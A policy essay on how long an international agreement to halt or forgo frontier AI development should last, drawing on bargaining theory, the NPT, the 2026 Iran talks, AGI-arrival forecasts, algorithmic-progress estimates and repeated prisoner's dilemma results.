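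No earlier treaty limits frontier AI, so negotiators would probably borrow from arms control, where terms of ten or fifteen years are familiar. Those terms suited missiles and centrifuges, but their frequent use is no evidence that they suit AI, which changes much faster.

### Longer agreements are harder to reach

The insurance theory explains why a state might refuse a permanent deal. A second theory explains why even states willing to sign one might take a long time to agree on it. Scholars of cooperation usually held that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but points out that it applies only after the states have agreed on terms, and that before then a long future gives them more to disagree over.

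In his model, two states must settle on one of two deals. State 1 gets *x* a year under the deal it prefers and *y* under the other, and state 2 gets whatever remains of one unit. Until one of them concedes, they go without an agreement at a yearly cost of *c₁* and *c₂*. Once they agree, each could still cheat, but cheating would end cooperation for good. The discount rate *r* measures how much less they value benefits that come later. If both deals are enforceable and neither state gives in at once, the expected delay is

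(*x* − *y*) / (*r* [1 + *c₁* + *c₂* − (*x* − *y*)]).

In Fearon's example, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10%. The expected delay is one year, and the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within that time. If they cared more about the future and discounted it at 5%, the expected delay would double to two years, and their chance of agreeing within the first year would fall to 39%.

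The delay grows because better terms are worth more when they last longer. At a discount rate of 10%, they are worth ten times their yearly value in a permanent deal and about four times their yearly value in a five-year deal. Fearon finds that states settle sooner on average when they can benefit from cooperation for only a limited time, because holding out uses up that time.

The result depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are possible. Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when states can offer compromises, as they usually can. In some models states agree immediately, and in others they still hold out to show how little they need a deal.

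A later statistical study, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), tested the idea on a random sample of agreements. Those without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. In the study's account, negotiators can choose between a quicker agreement and a potentially more durable one. But some of the difference may arise because states save permanent terms for their most difficult and important agreements, which would take longer to negotiate anyway.

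Apart from providing insurance, a short first agreement may be faster to negotiate. Delay creates a problem for AI that most treaties don't face, because companies keep advancing the frontier during the talks. If a five-year halt took one year to negotiate and a permanent halt took two, the permanent halt would start from a more advanced and possibly more dangerous level of technology. If AGI could arrive as early as 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks, the permanent halt might come too late.

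A state that expects its position to improve will still hold out, however short the term. Fearon quotes a June 1955 memo in which US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not sustain the arms race indefinitely. Dulles also argued that American military potential gave the United States bargaining power it should not "cheaply" give up. A government that believes its companies are about to pull ahead in AI could reason the same way.

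### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25 years

The NPT is Koremenos's main historical case. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits all other members not to acquire nuclear weapons, so, as with the ten-year AI promise, some states give up what others keep. The American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 both set no end date. American officials wrongly expected regular review conferences to satisfy the states that objected.

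The strongest objections came from Western Europe, according to Onderco. In January 1967, a senior German official told the Americans he worried about whether German industry could keep up with modern technology. Switzerland considered a permanent commitment hardly conceivable in a field developing so quickly and unpredictably. It also didn't want to tie its hands indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own weapons. Italy feared for European political cooperation and the regional balance of power. Its representative, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against putting future generations in "an iron corset", which might burst if it could not be adjusted to history.

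During negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Italy proposed a fixed term of unspecified length. The treaty would then renew for the same period, except for states that gave six months' notice that they were leaving. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit. The final joint draft set the term at 25 years, apparently because the nuclear age was barely 25 years old. Germany had wanted five to ten years. The treaty already let states withdraw in an emergency, so the European governments evidently thought that this right was not enough protection.

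They obtained something weaker than a sunset clause. Twenty-five years after the treaty came into force, a conference would decide by majority whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The conference could not choose to let the treaty lapse on that date.

When the conference met in 1995, the European allies no longer objected. They had learned some of what they had wanted to know, including that the treaty did not prevent European integration, as Koremenos's model would describe. But Onderco also credits American conventional military assistance, security guarantees and a growing sense in Europe that nuclear weapons were undesirable. The allies changed their minds partly because the United States had improved the bargain, not just because they had learned more about the original one.

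By then the main opposition came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Critics of indefinite extension argued that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm, and wanted to extend the treaty for successive periods or attach conditions to keep pressure on them. On 11 May 1995, the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. As part of the same package, it adopted a stronger review process and a set of principles on non-proliferation and disarmament.

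The critics had used the end date as leverage, which the insurance theory largely ignores. They already knew how the treaty divided the benefits, and they wanted concessions from the nuclear powers in return for continuing it. Permanence took that leverage away. Review conferences still meet, but the one held in April and May 2026 failed to agree on a final document. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, reports that this was the third failure in a row, which had never happened before, but rejects the view that it is catastrophic for the treaty. Permanence has kept the limits in force through these disputes, but it has given the states without nuclear weapons less influence over those that have them.

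The NPT supports the theory's claim that uncertainty leads states to demand an end date. It is less useful for deciding how long the term should be, because its 25-year term looks like a political compromise rather than an estimate of how long the parties would need to learn.

### Iran and the United States in 2026

The length of the term was again in dispute when the United States and Iran negotiated in 2026. According to press reports, the United States asked for a 20-year halt to uranium enrichment, and Iran offered five. Reports also mentioned a 15-year compromise and a clause that would lengthen the halt if Iran violated it. President Trump reportedly objected to the 20-year figure. These second-hand accounts of negotiating positions deserve less weight than a treaty text.

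In Koremenos's model, one end date protects both parties, since either might turn out to have the worse share. With a halt on Iranian enrichment, however, each additional year disadvantages Iran and benefits the United States, so the two sides are bargaining over how long it lasts. Fearon's model, in which each side holds out for the terms it prefers, fits this case better. It would also fit the ten-year AI promise, because the state making the promise would want a shorter term than the states paying for it.

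The 2015 deal also limited Iran's enrichment level for 15 years. If Copelovitch and Putnam are right, we would expect negotiators to reuse an old figure, but 15 is also an unsurprising compromise between five and 20. The two terms are not equivalent, because the 2015 deal only capped enrichment, whereas a halt would allow none.

Under a clause that lengthens the halt after a violation, Iran could no longer cheat in year 12 and still expect its obligations to end in year 15. But somebody would have to decide what counted as a violation, and the dispute over snapback shows how difficult that can become. The clause would also do nothing if Iran obeyed every rule and then expanded its programme lawfully, which is the scenario that worried critics of the 2015 deal.

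### When one party gains a decisive lead in AI

Under the insurance theory, states should want an end date in an AI agreement because they are very uncertain about when AGI will arrive, who will build it and how much it will be worth. But the end date protects them only if they learn something useful while the agreement is in force and can then renegotiate from roughly equal positions.

How much states learn depends on the kind of agreement. A state that renounces frontier AI alone can watch what happens elsewhere. If AI transforms its rivals' economies in year 3, it will know its promise was costly, although it may have to wait until year 10 to respond. In a mutual halt, the parties would learn how well inspection works and what the halt costs them, but not what more advanced AI would do, because nobody would be building it. If five years pass without a disaster, the halt may have prevented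 one, or there may never have been much danger. By Koremenos's own account, this kind of noise makes renegotiation less valuable.

The assumption that states will renegotiate on equal terms is less likely to hold. In the 2001 model, renegotiation reflects what the parties have learned but not any change in their bargaining power, so the unlucky state in the earlier example could expect its share to return from two units to five. But if the other state built AGI during the first period, it might gain a decisive lead, one so large that its rivals could neither catch up nor effectively retaliate. It would then have no reason to restore an equal division, and the insurance that the renouncing state expected from renegotiation would fail when that state most needed it.

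Fearon treats the state that loses less from having no agreement as the more powerful one, and finds that it is less willing to abide by terms that disadvantage it. The less it loses without a deal, the more likely it is that only deals in its favour are enforceable. He also notes that the threat of retaliation can fail to deter violations when current events change future bargaining power. His example is a civil war, in which a faction that takes over the state can permanently weaken its opponents with a single betrayal. A government with a decisive lead in AI might be in a similar position.

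Koremenos (2002), in *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?*, argues that states can choose terms and renegotiation provisions that take account of shifts in power, even unpredictable ones. The paper's case is coffee, where Brazil's share of the export quota fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 agreement. So the theory can handle a state losing about a fifth of its share over two decades, among producers who all still wanted a cartel. A decisive lead in AI could emerge much faster, and it could leave the leader with no need for an agreement.

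The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers little reassurance to states worried that someone else will gain a decisive lead in AI. The nuclear powers already had their advantage when they negotiated the treaty, so the other members knew what they were accepting. In 1995, a majority of members could legally decide how long the treaty would continue, but no majority could force whoever holds a decisive AI lead to share it.

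Such a lead is far from certain. The United States leads China by only months, and a gap that small might close after AGI arrives. If it did, the parties would renegotiate on unequal but workable terms, much as the coffee producers did. If AGI has not arrived when the term ends, the renouncing state could still threaten to enter the race, and the others would have a reason to offer it good terms for staying out.

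An end date therefore best protects a state that forgoes frontier AI while others develop it against the milder risks that AI proves moderately more valuable than expected or that the promised benefits disappoint. It protects poorly against the early arrival of AGI elsewhere. A state that fears this would do better to demand benefits that it receives during the term and that others cannot easily take back, because a promise of generous treatment at the renegotiation would depend on the leader's goodwill.

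The theory fits a mutual halt better. If all the leading states stop, none of them should gain a decisive lead during the term, and they can meet at the end in roughly the positions they started from. This depends on the halt holding. A secret project or a country outside the agreement could produce the lead that the parties meant to prevent, and the members that had kept their promises would then have to negotiate from a weaker position.

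## How long a term must be when the arrival date is uncertain

Negotiators who accept the case for an end date still have to choose how many years the agreement will last. They can't know whether AGI will arrive before it lapses, but they can work out how well a given term would perform under different beliefs about the arrival date. Because the inputs are guesses, these calculations are illustrations rather than forecasts. They are mainly useful for showing which guesses affect the result.

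### The chance that AGI arrives within the term

A state that gives up frontier AI alone hardly changes the arrival date, so it can take the date as given when it decides how long to promise. The simplest assumption is that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it does. The median forecast then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If the median is *m* years away, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives within *m* years and a 75% chance that it arrives within 2*m*. For a term of *D* years, the chance is

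1 − 2^(−*D*/*m*).

Suppose a promise is signed in January 2027. If the median arrival date for AGI is four years later, in early 2031, which is between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and Metaculus, AGI has a 58% chance of arriving during a five-year promise and a 93% chance of arriving during a 15-year one. If the median is 24 years later, in early 2051, which is close to the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2050, the chances are 13% and 35%.

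A government could also set the term by deciding how much risk to accept. If it wants at most a one-in-four chance that AGI arrives during its promise, it can offer ten years on the slower forecast but only 20 months on the faster one. If the median forecast for AGI's arrival is one year away, which is roughly the AI Futures Project's view, the government could offer five months.

### What the promise costs

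Missing out on AGI next year costs a state more than missing out in 20 years, because governments value distant benefits less. Suppose the state would otherwise have been one of the developers when AGI arrived. Let *h* = ln 2/*m* be the yearly rate of arrival, which is about 0.17 for a median of four years and 0.03 for a median of 24. Let *r* be the yearly discount rate. At each moment *t*, the likelihood that AGI arrives just then is *h*e^(−*ht*), and a benefit received then is worth e^(−*rt*) of its value today. Adding up the product of the two over the whole term gives the price of the promise, as a share of the value of being a developer at arrival:

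*h*/(*h* + *r*) × (1 − e^(−(*h* + *r*)*D*)).

A discount rate of 3% is the medium value that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on how long to delay advanced AI. At that rate, the formula gives these prices:

| Length of promise | Chance of arrival, median 4 years | Price, median 4 years | Chance of arrival, median 24 years | Price, median 24 years |
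|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 58% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.13 |
| 10 years | 82% | 0.74 | 25% | 0.22 |
| 15 years | 93% | 0.81 | 35% | 0.29 |
| Permanent | 100% | 0.85 | 100% | 0.49 |

By their own estimates, a state that expects AGI soon gives up more by promising not to build it for five years than a state that expects it late gives up by promising never to build it. The first state's annual loss is also largest at the start, falling from 0.16 in the first year of restraint to 0.025 in the tenth, while the second state's falls slowly, from 0.028 to 0.017. From the 13th year on, the second state loses slightly more with each extra year than the first. A government that expects AGI soon should therefore bargain hard over whether to sign, and worry less about whether the term is ten or 15 years.

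A bargain is easy to reach if the renouncing state expects AGI late and the states compensating it expect AGI soon. The renouncing state would accept 0.22 for ten years of restraint, while the others think it is giving up 0.74. But if the others are right, the renouncing state will later discover that it accepted far too little and will be tempted to break its promise.

In the opposite case, the renouncing state wants 0.74 and the others think 0.22 is fair. Changing the length of the term does not close the gap, since the two figures are 0.54 and 0.13 at five years and 0.81 and 0.29 at 15. A payment that depends on when AGI arrives might close it. States that think AGI is decades away should be willing to promise a large sum if it arrives during the term, and the renouncing state would value that promise highly. But the payment would fall due just as the payer gained AGI, when the renouncing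 state might be unable to enforce it.

### The assumptions behind these prices

The assumption of a constant yearly chance that AGI arrives matters most. If everyone knew that AGI would arrive in exactly four years, a state would give up nothing with a three-year promise and its whole stake with a five-year promise. Real forecasts are less precise, and some come close to a constant chance. If the Metaculus range of October 2028 to June 2045 covered the middle half of the probability, as ranges on that site usually do, a constant chance with the same median would put the middle half between December 2028 and early 2041. The two ranges match well at the early end, which matters most for terms of a few years.

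The formula also assumes that the state loses everything if AGI arrives on the last day of the term and nothing if it arrives a day later. In practice, a state would need time to catch up after the promise lapsed. If that takes three years, a five-year promise leaves it exposed for eight years. The chance of missing the arrival then rises from 58% to 75% on the faster forecast, and from 13% to 21% on the slower one. A withdrawal clause shortens the exposure by letting the state start catching up before the term ends.

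Finally, few states would be developing frontier AI when AGI arrives, even if they had made no promise to forgo it. A country with a one-in-ten chance of doing so gives up a tenth as much by promising as a country that is certain to. The states that give up the least by promising are therefore those whose restraint the others need least.

### How far a mutual halt moves the arrival date

When the leading states all stop, the term itself changes the arrival date. Let *T* be the number of years of unrestricted work that remain before AGI, and let *s* be the speed of progress during the halt, as a fraction of normal. A halt of *D* years uses up *sD* years of the work. The rest begins when the limits lapse, so AGI arrives in year

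*T* + (1 − *s*)*D*, provided that *sD* is less than *T*.

Suppose AGI is four years of full-speed work away (*T* = 4) and a halt slows developers to half speed (*s* = 0.5). A five-year halt leaves a year and a half of work, so AGI arrives in year 6.5. Under a ten-year halt, developers finish the work in year 8, while the limits are still in force. AGI could then arrive without anybody breaking the agreement.

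The longest term that makes a difference is *T*/*s*, which is eight years in this example. Slowing progress to a quarter of its normal speed raises this limit to 16 years, and slowing it to a tenth raises it to 40. If only one year of work remains, as the AI Futures Project's forecast implies, AGI arrives after two years at half speed, even if the agreement runs longer.

The same method works when *T* is uncertain. Slowing progress to a fraction *s* of its unrestricted speed stretches the median arrival time from *m* to *m*/*s*. If the median is four years, AGI has an 82% chance of arriving within ten years of unrestricted work. A ten-year slowdown to half speed lowers that chance to 58%, and one to quarter speed lowers it to 35%. The value for *m* should come from a forecast that assumes full-speed development. Using the Metaculus median, which already allows for some delay, would count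 part of the delay twice.

### Algorithmic progress under a compute cap

Developers under a compute cap can still find better algorithms and data, which let them reach a given capability with less compute. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress and express it as a yearly factor. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), progress of 3× a year cuts the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed for a training run from 10,000 in 2022 to about 1,000 in 2024. After five years at that rate, developers under a fixed cap could build what would have taken 243 times the cap at the start.

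DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as Scher and colleagues would allow. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could match R1 within their ceiling about 15 months after its release. That would be in spring 2026, before the hypothetical ten-year promise begins in January 2027.

The 3× figure comes from a 2024 study of pre-training, the main phase of a language model's training, between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3 to 4×, but some newer estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. It then measures how capability rises with compute within three families of Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe, and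 attributes the remaining improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data. Its central estimate is 6× a year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from a group that researches AI trends, gives a best guess of about 10× once it includes the later phases of training. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours a halt and employs Scher and several of his colleagues. MIRI's estimate measures how fast later developers can cheaply match what others have already achieved, and one participant in a discussion of it on the forum LessWrong considered it too high.

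*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests a much lower rate, which Epoch AI calculates to be about 2.2× a year.

| Source | Yearly factor | Range | Effective compute under a fixed cap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, as Epoch AI calculates | 2.2× | Not given | 55 times |
| The 2024 pre-training study | 3× | Not given | 243 times |
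| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | About 7,800 times |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 100,000 times |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 16–60× | A million times or more |

Epoch AI collected published estimates of the yearly factor, which range from 1.1× to 300×. Small differences in this factor compound into large ones over five years, so nobody drafting a treaty today can say what a fixed cap would permit by the end of that period.

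These factors are not the same as *s*, because a hundredfold gain in effective compute does not make a model a hundred times as capable. Ho and colleagues provide a capability scale that can be used to convert them. Frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year on this scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Dividing by 0.55 gives an *s* of roughly one half, with a range of about 0.2 to 0.9. With four years of work remaining, AGI would arrive after about seven years under a cap alone, with a range of four to 22 years.

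### Why a cap might slow progress more than this

The estimate of one half comes from years in which companies were also buying far more compute, and some of the gains may have depended on that growth. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without well-known innovations. Most innovations saved the same fraction of compute at every scale, and together they cut the compute needed less than tenfold. But the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers, the design behind today's language models, cut it about eightfold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one.

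When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, that switch and a better rule for balancing model size against data explained 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. If so, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from a few old ideas whose benefits grew as companies scaled up. A fixed cap would stop those gains from growing, and *s* would be well below one half.

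However, Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³, a hundred thousand times more compute. Models have also kept improving over the last year without much growth in training compute, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to better data. One way to get better data is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, a small language model trained this way, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. If a halt let companies keep running their existing models, they could distill them into new models below the cap, unless the treaty also banned this.

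A cap could also slow progress by depriving researchers of compute for experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original experiments used. Limiting experiments to either the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute.

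Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the compute actually needed may have been higher. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. Compute requirements are also growing about 2.5-fold each year, and Barnett expects the typical innovation of 2028 to need around 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap might therefore slow future research more than it would have slowed past research.

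The two studies are compatible. Discovering the transformer took little compute, about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but its largest benefits came when companies trained enormous models. Under a cap, researchers could keep finding such ideas but would gain less from them at first. Once the cap lapsed, companies could immediately apply those ideas at full scale. Computing capacity may also have grown during the halt, an effect that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models. The formula for a mutual halt ignores both effects, so it probably overestimates how long AGI would take to arrive after the limits end.

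### Limits on research

A cap alone leaves *s* high, so the proposals for a long halt also restrict research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments would probably need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues would ban only AI research that advances towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or undermines verification. They would rely on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to check compliance.

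Nobody has tried this, so nobody has measured how far it would lower *s*. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, which helps, because a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and states that refuse to open their military data centres may also refuse to open classified research programmes. Barnett also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because a published method stays known after a treaty bans further work on it.

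The limits would weaken further if AI systems did the research, since interviews would no longer cover most of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that improving algorithms is intellectual work that AI may automate relatively early. If METR is right that AI already accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, a halt that let companies keep running their current models would leave them with capable research tools. Limits on research are therefore likely to work better if they start before AI can do most of the work. For a halt that starts later, any estimate of *s* from past data may be too low.

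### Whether safety work is ready in time

Delaying AGI helps only if people use the delay to make it safer. Suppose safety work needs *W* years. The halt succeeds if AGI arrives no earlier than year *W*. If AGI would arrive in four years without limits (*T* = 4) and the limits halve the speed of progress (*s* = 0.5), seven years of safety work requires a six-year term. With a five-year term, AGI arrives six months too early. If safety work needs nine years, no term is long enough, because AGI arrives in year 8 even if the limits never expire. If the limits instead slowed progress to a quarter of its normal speed, a term of just under seven years would allow nine years of safety work.

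Estimates of *W* are even weaker than estimates of *T*. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. The scenario's most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a chosen risk limit allows. If developers devoted all their compute to safety, they could halve the danger every 2.9 months and would need at least 17.2 months to reach the limit. That limit is lax, as it permits almost a 5% chance of catastrophe each month.

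The time required depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, research half as productive would need nearly three years, and research a tenth as productive would need more than 14. Making the risk limit 50 times stricter would only about double the original 17 months. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the necessary understanding could take decades of dedicated research. Gan's numbers rest on one group's judgements and the estimate of decades on another's, so neither can justify a particular term.

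### Terms that are too short and terms that are too long

A term that is too short ends just before the danger it was meant to cover. The five-year halt in the example delays AGI until 18 months after the limits lapse, and every party races again during those months. Treating *W* as a strict deadline overstates the problem. Gan and Bostrom both model safety as improving gradually, so a halt that ended six months too early would still have lowered the risk.

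A term that is too long forgoes benefits that AI could have brought. Bostrom notes that about 62 million people die every year and that superintelligent AI might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average and that success would extend this to 1,400. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it now would lengthen their lives on average if the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be about one third.

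When Bostrom accounts for safety improving during a delay, the best delay is usually under ten years, and a 3% discount rate lengthens it. Very fast safety progress favours launching earlier because a short wait is enough, and so does very slow progress, because waiting achieves little. A halt also has to last longer than the delay it produces. If AI progress continues at half speed during the halt, a four-year delay takes an eight-year halt.

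In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and he says in a note that he left out the analysis from the standpoint of minimising existential risk. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would accept longer delays, since waiting a few more years would do those generations little harm, while extinction would prevent them from existing. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's support for moving quickly abhorrent in present circumstances.

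Researchers also disagree about when to stop. Bostrom suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, while Scher and colleagues want to halt before AI can automate AI research. A later pause might help safety researchers learn more, because they could study systems closer to the dangerous ones, but it might also be much harder to enforce. Barnett observes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips while running it takes only a few, and that states could not prove to each other that they had deleted every copy.

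Long terms are also harder to enforce, because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the hardware needed to cheat. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips when the agreement is signed would fit on 16 after about six years, and one that needs 100,000 would fit after about eight. At 10× a year, the 10,000-chip run would fit in less than three years. The parties could lower the threshold over time, but inspectors would then have to monitor more and more small clusters. A 20-year halt without effective limits on research would probably become unenforceable well before it expired.

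### One long term or several short ones

Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last decades, have a strong argument against short terms, because each expiry could end the halt too early. A 20-year halt made up of five-year terms needs three renewals. If each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 51%. Finke adds that a known expiry date lets companies and other interested groups concentrate their lobbying around it.

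The case for short terms is that the parties would learn during each one, in the way Koremenos describes, and could adjust the next. For example, they would find out how fast algorithms improve under a cap. Finke suggests that a fixed term ending in a vote on extension could serve as a stopgap while the parties develop better conditions for relaxing the limits.

Short terms suit a one-sided promise particularly well. Suppose a state gives equal weight to two forecasts of AGI's arrival, one with a median of four years and the other with a median of 24. Its loss from a five-year promise is 0.33. If AGI has not arrived after five years, the state should put only a 33% chance on the faster forecast, and its loss from promising another five years is 0.26. A state that had signed for 15 years at the start would have accepted a loss based on its original equal weighting.

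For a mutual halt, the length of the term also determines what happens when the parties disagree. As Finke notes, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all consent. They can therefore end a long term early if it turns out to be unnecessary, but any one party can keep it in force by refusing. With a short term, one major power can end the halt by declining to renew. If an unprepared arrival of AGI is the worse mistake, the long term is safer. But if four years of work remain and progress continues at half its normal pace, AGI would arrive after eight years, so a 20-year term would delay it no more than an eight-year one.

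## Whether an end date invites a state to wait

A state that wants frontier AI but has promised to forgo it for ten years does not need to cheat. It can keep every rule, take the benefits and start work in year 11. Critics of the Iran deal had a similar worry, that Iran would patiently sit out its limits. The argument that a sunset clause invites waiting has four premises:

1. The state keeps its capacity to develop frontier AI during the term, or can regain it soon afterwards.
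2. It expects more from being free after the end date than from renewing its promise.
3. It is patient enough for that later freedom to matter to it now.
4. The other parties cannot make renewal worth its while.

If all four hold, the state will comply until the end date and then resume development. Suppose the agreement is worth 3 units a year to the state and unrestricted AI development is worth 5, but sanctions for breaking the promise would reduce the 5 to 2. If the promise is permanent, the state complies because 3 is more than 2. With a ten-year promise, it gets 3 a year for ten years and 5 a year afterward, because nobody punishes a state for resuming development once its promise has expired.

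The premises may not hold. For example, if the state loses its capacity to develop frontier AI because its researchers move abroad and its chips age, freedom in year 11 may be worth less than 3, and the state will want to renew the agreement. The other parties can influence this somewhat through how they compensate the state. Data centres on its own territory would help it resume development later more than access to computing abroad would.

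If the state comes to prefer staying in the agreement to being free of it, as Western European governments did with the NPT by 1995, the end date only requires the other parties to negotiate an extension.

Impatience makes a government less likely to wait for the end date but more likely to break out early. At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit ten years away keeps 74% of its value, but at 10% it keeps 37% and at 20% only 14%. A government that discounts so heavily has little reason to wait for year 11, but it also cares less about the benefits it would lose in later years by cheating now.

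Finally, the other parties may be able to secure renewal by offering larger benefits. In the example, they would have to raise the benefits from 3 to at least 5 a year, which makes sense if the state's restraint is worth that much to them. But once they are known to do this, even a state with no interest in frontier AI has a reason to look as if it is waiting. And the state may refuse any offer if it expects the other parties to gain a decisive lead and then stop providing the benefits.

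### How a known ending can undo cooperation

The waiting argument assumes the state will comply until the end date. Game theory gives a reason to doubt even that, at least when the halt is mutual and each party's restraint depends on the others'.

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 65 points if both cooperate and 35 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets 10. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (100 instead of 65) or defects (35 instead of 10). Two self-interested players who meet once will both defect and get 35 each, although they would have got 65 each by cooperating.

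Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may cooperate because each can threaten to stop if the other defects. But if both know that they will play exactly ten rounds, both will defect in round 10, when there is no future cooperation to lose. Since they will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, they have no reason to cooperate in round 9 either. The same applies to round 8 and every round before it. If the rounds are the years of a ten-year halt, then by this reasoning the parties will start cheating in year 1.

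The reasoning has no place to start if the players never know which round is the last. Let *δ* be the probability that another round follows the current one, and suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates expects 65/(1 − *δ*) points in total. A player who defects now gets 100, followed by 35 in each later round, for an expected total of 100 + 35*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good if

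*δ* ≥ (100 − 65)/(100 − 35) ≈ 0.54.

If the chance of another round is one half, cooperating yields 130 points and defecting 135, so cooperation fails. If the chance is three quarters, cooperating yields 260 and defecting 205. The threshold above which cooperation is possible depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation yields 75 points a round and mutual defection 45, the threshold falls to 25/55, or about 0.45. Mutual defection remains possible even above the threshold, since nobody gains by cooperating alone.

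For a state, *δ* combines the chance that the agreement survives another year with how much the state values next year's benefits relative to this year's. If the agreement has a 90% chance of surviving each year and the government discounts the future at 3% a year, *δ* is about 0.87.

The unravelling argument also requires both players to know exactly which round is last, and to know that the other knows it. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation can become possible even if the players know the number of rounds to within one. A treaty's end date is public, but the parties may still be unsure whether they will extend the treaty.

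### Why cooperation can survive a known end

A small doubt about the other player can have the same effect. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues suppose that one player sees a small chance that the opponent always plays tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. A self-interested opponent then has a reputation to protect, because defecting first would reveal that it is not a tit-for-tat player, and both would defect in every remaining round. While many rounds remain, the opponent does better by imitating tit for tat, so the first player can profitably cooperate too.

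Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the length of the game. With the payoffs of 65, 35, 100 and 10 and a one-in-ten chance of tit for tat, their formula guarantees cooperation while more than about 80 rounds remain, provided the players don't settle on an outcome that both could improve on. If each month of a ten-year halt counts as a round, the players would cooperate for at least the first 40 months. Kreps and colleagues say the limit is loose, so cooperation might last much longer.

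In another version of the model, each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to taking advantage of a cooperating partner. This version is closer to a mutual halt, because a government that fears AGI may want to hold back as long as its rivals do. Cooperation can then last until the final few rounds, but only if both players are unsure of the other's preferences, and it could also turn out that neither ever cooperates.

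The model also implies that a state that is merely waiting is hard to identify. Kreps and colleagues find that while many rounds remain, a self-interested player behaves exactly as a tit-for-tat player would, so the other player learns nothing from watching. Seven years of perfect compliance would likewise be weak evidence about what a state will do in year 11. The six powers that negotiated with Iran hoped to gain confidence in its intentions over time, but Iran would have had reason to comply even if it had only been waiting for the limits to expire.

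### What happens in the laboratory

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared games with known and random endings. The players were 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played for money. No two students played each other in more than one game. In half the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. In the other half, the students knew the number of rounds, which Dal Bó set equal to the expected length of the random games. The table shows how often players cooperated from their fourth game onwards, once they had some practice.

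| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, four rounds expected (*δ* = ¾) | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Known, four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
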